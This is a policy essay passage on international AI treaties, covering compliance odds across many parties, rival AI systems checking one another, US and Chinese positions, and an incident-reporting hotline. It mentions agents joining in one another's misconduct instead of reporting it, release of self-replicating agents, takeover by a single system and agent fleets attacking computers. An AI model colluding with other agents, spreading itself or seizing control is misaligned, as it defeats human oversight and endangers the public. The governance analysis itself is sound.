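A treaty seems harder to apply to many AI systems than to one. A treaty about agents concerns almost anyone with a server, rather than the few companies and few dozen buildings involved in the largest training runs. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 86% with three parties but only 21% with 30.

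Anyone making this argument can confuse the number of agents with the number of parties to a treaty. Most agents run on chips in a few countries, so a treaty among those countries could cover a large share of agents, however many there were. A single breach also matters more for some rules than for others. One release of a self-replicating agent might be enough to defeat a ban on releasing them. But if 30 states agreed that marketplaces must be able to halt trading and only 24 complied, the markets in those 24 would still be safer.

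The evidence gives limited support to the argument that many AI systems with different owners will keep one another in check, so that no single system can take over and treaties are less necessary. Different models share many errors, and agents have sometimes joined in one another's misconduct instead of reporting it. A balance of power also does nothing to prevent an accident between the powers, such as the false alarm in Critch's "flash war".

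Plurality reduces the need for treaties when a state can protect itself. Each country can require identifiers and circuit breakers in its own marketplaces without waiting for others. It still needs other countries' cooperation when a cascade crosses borders, and nearly every country's cooperation when a single release could spread anywhere. So under the population view, states probably need several narrow agreements with different members more than one large treaty.

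In September 2025 the US government told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI needs careful management, but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". China views international institutions more favourably, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. It also objects to the export controls that restrict its access to advanced chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep those controls while coordinating with China on safety. A common limit on computing capacity would be difficult to negotiate while one side is trying to restrict the other's supply of chips.

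Incident reporting is a more promising subject for agreement, because neither side has to give up any capacity. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China during a state visit in September 2026. If a fleet of agents in one country began attacking computers in the other, the first country's government could use the hotline to say that it hadn't ordered the attack, identify the agents and explain how it was stopping them. The other government couldn't verify the denial, but it could watch its own networks to see whether the attack stopped.
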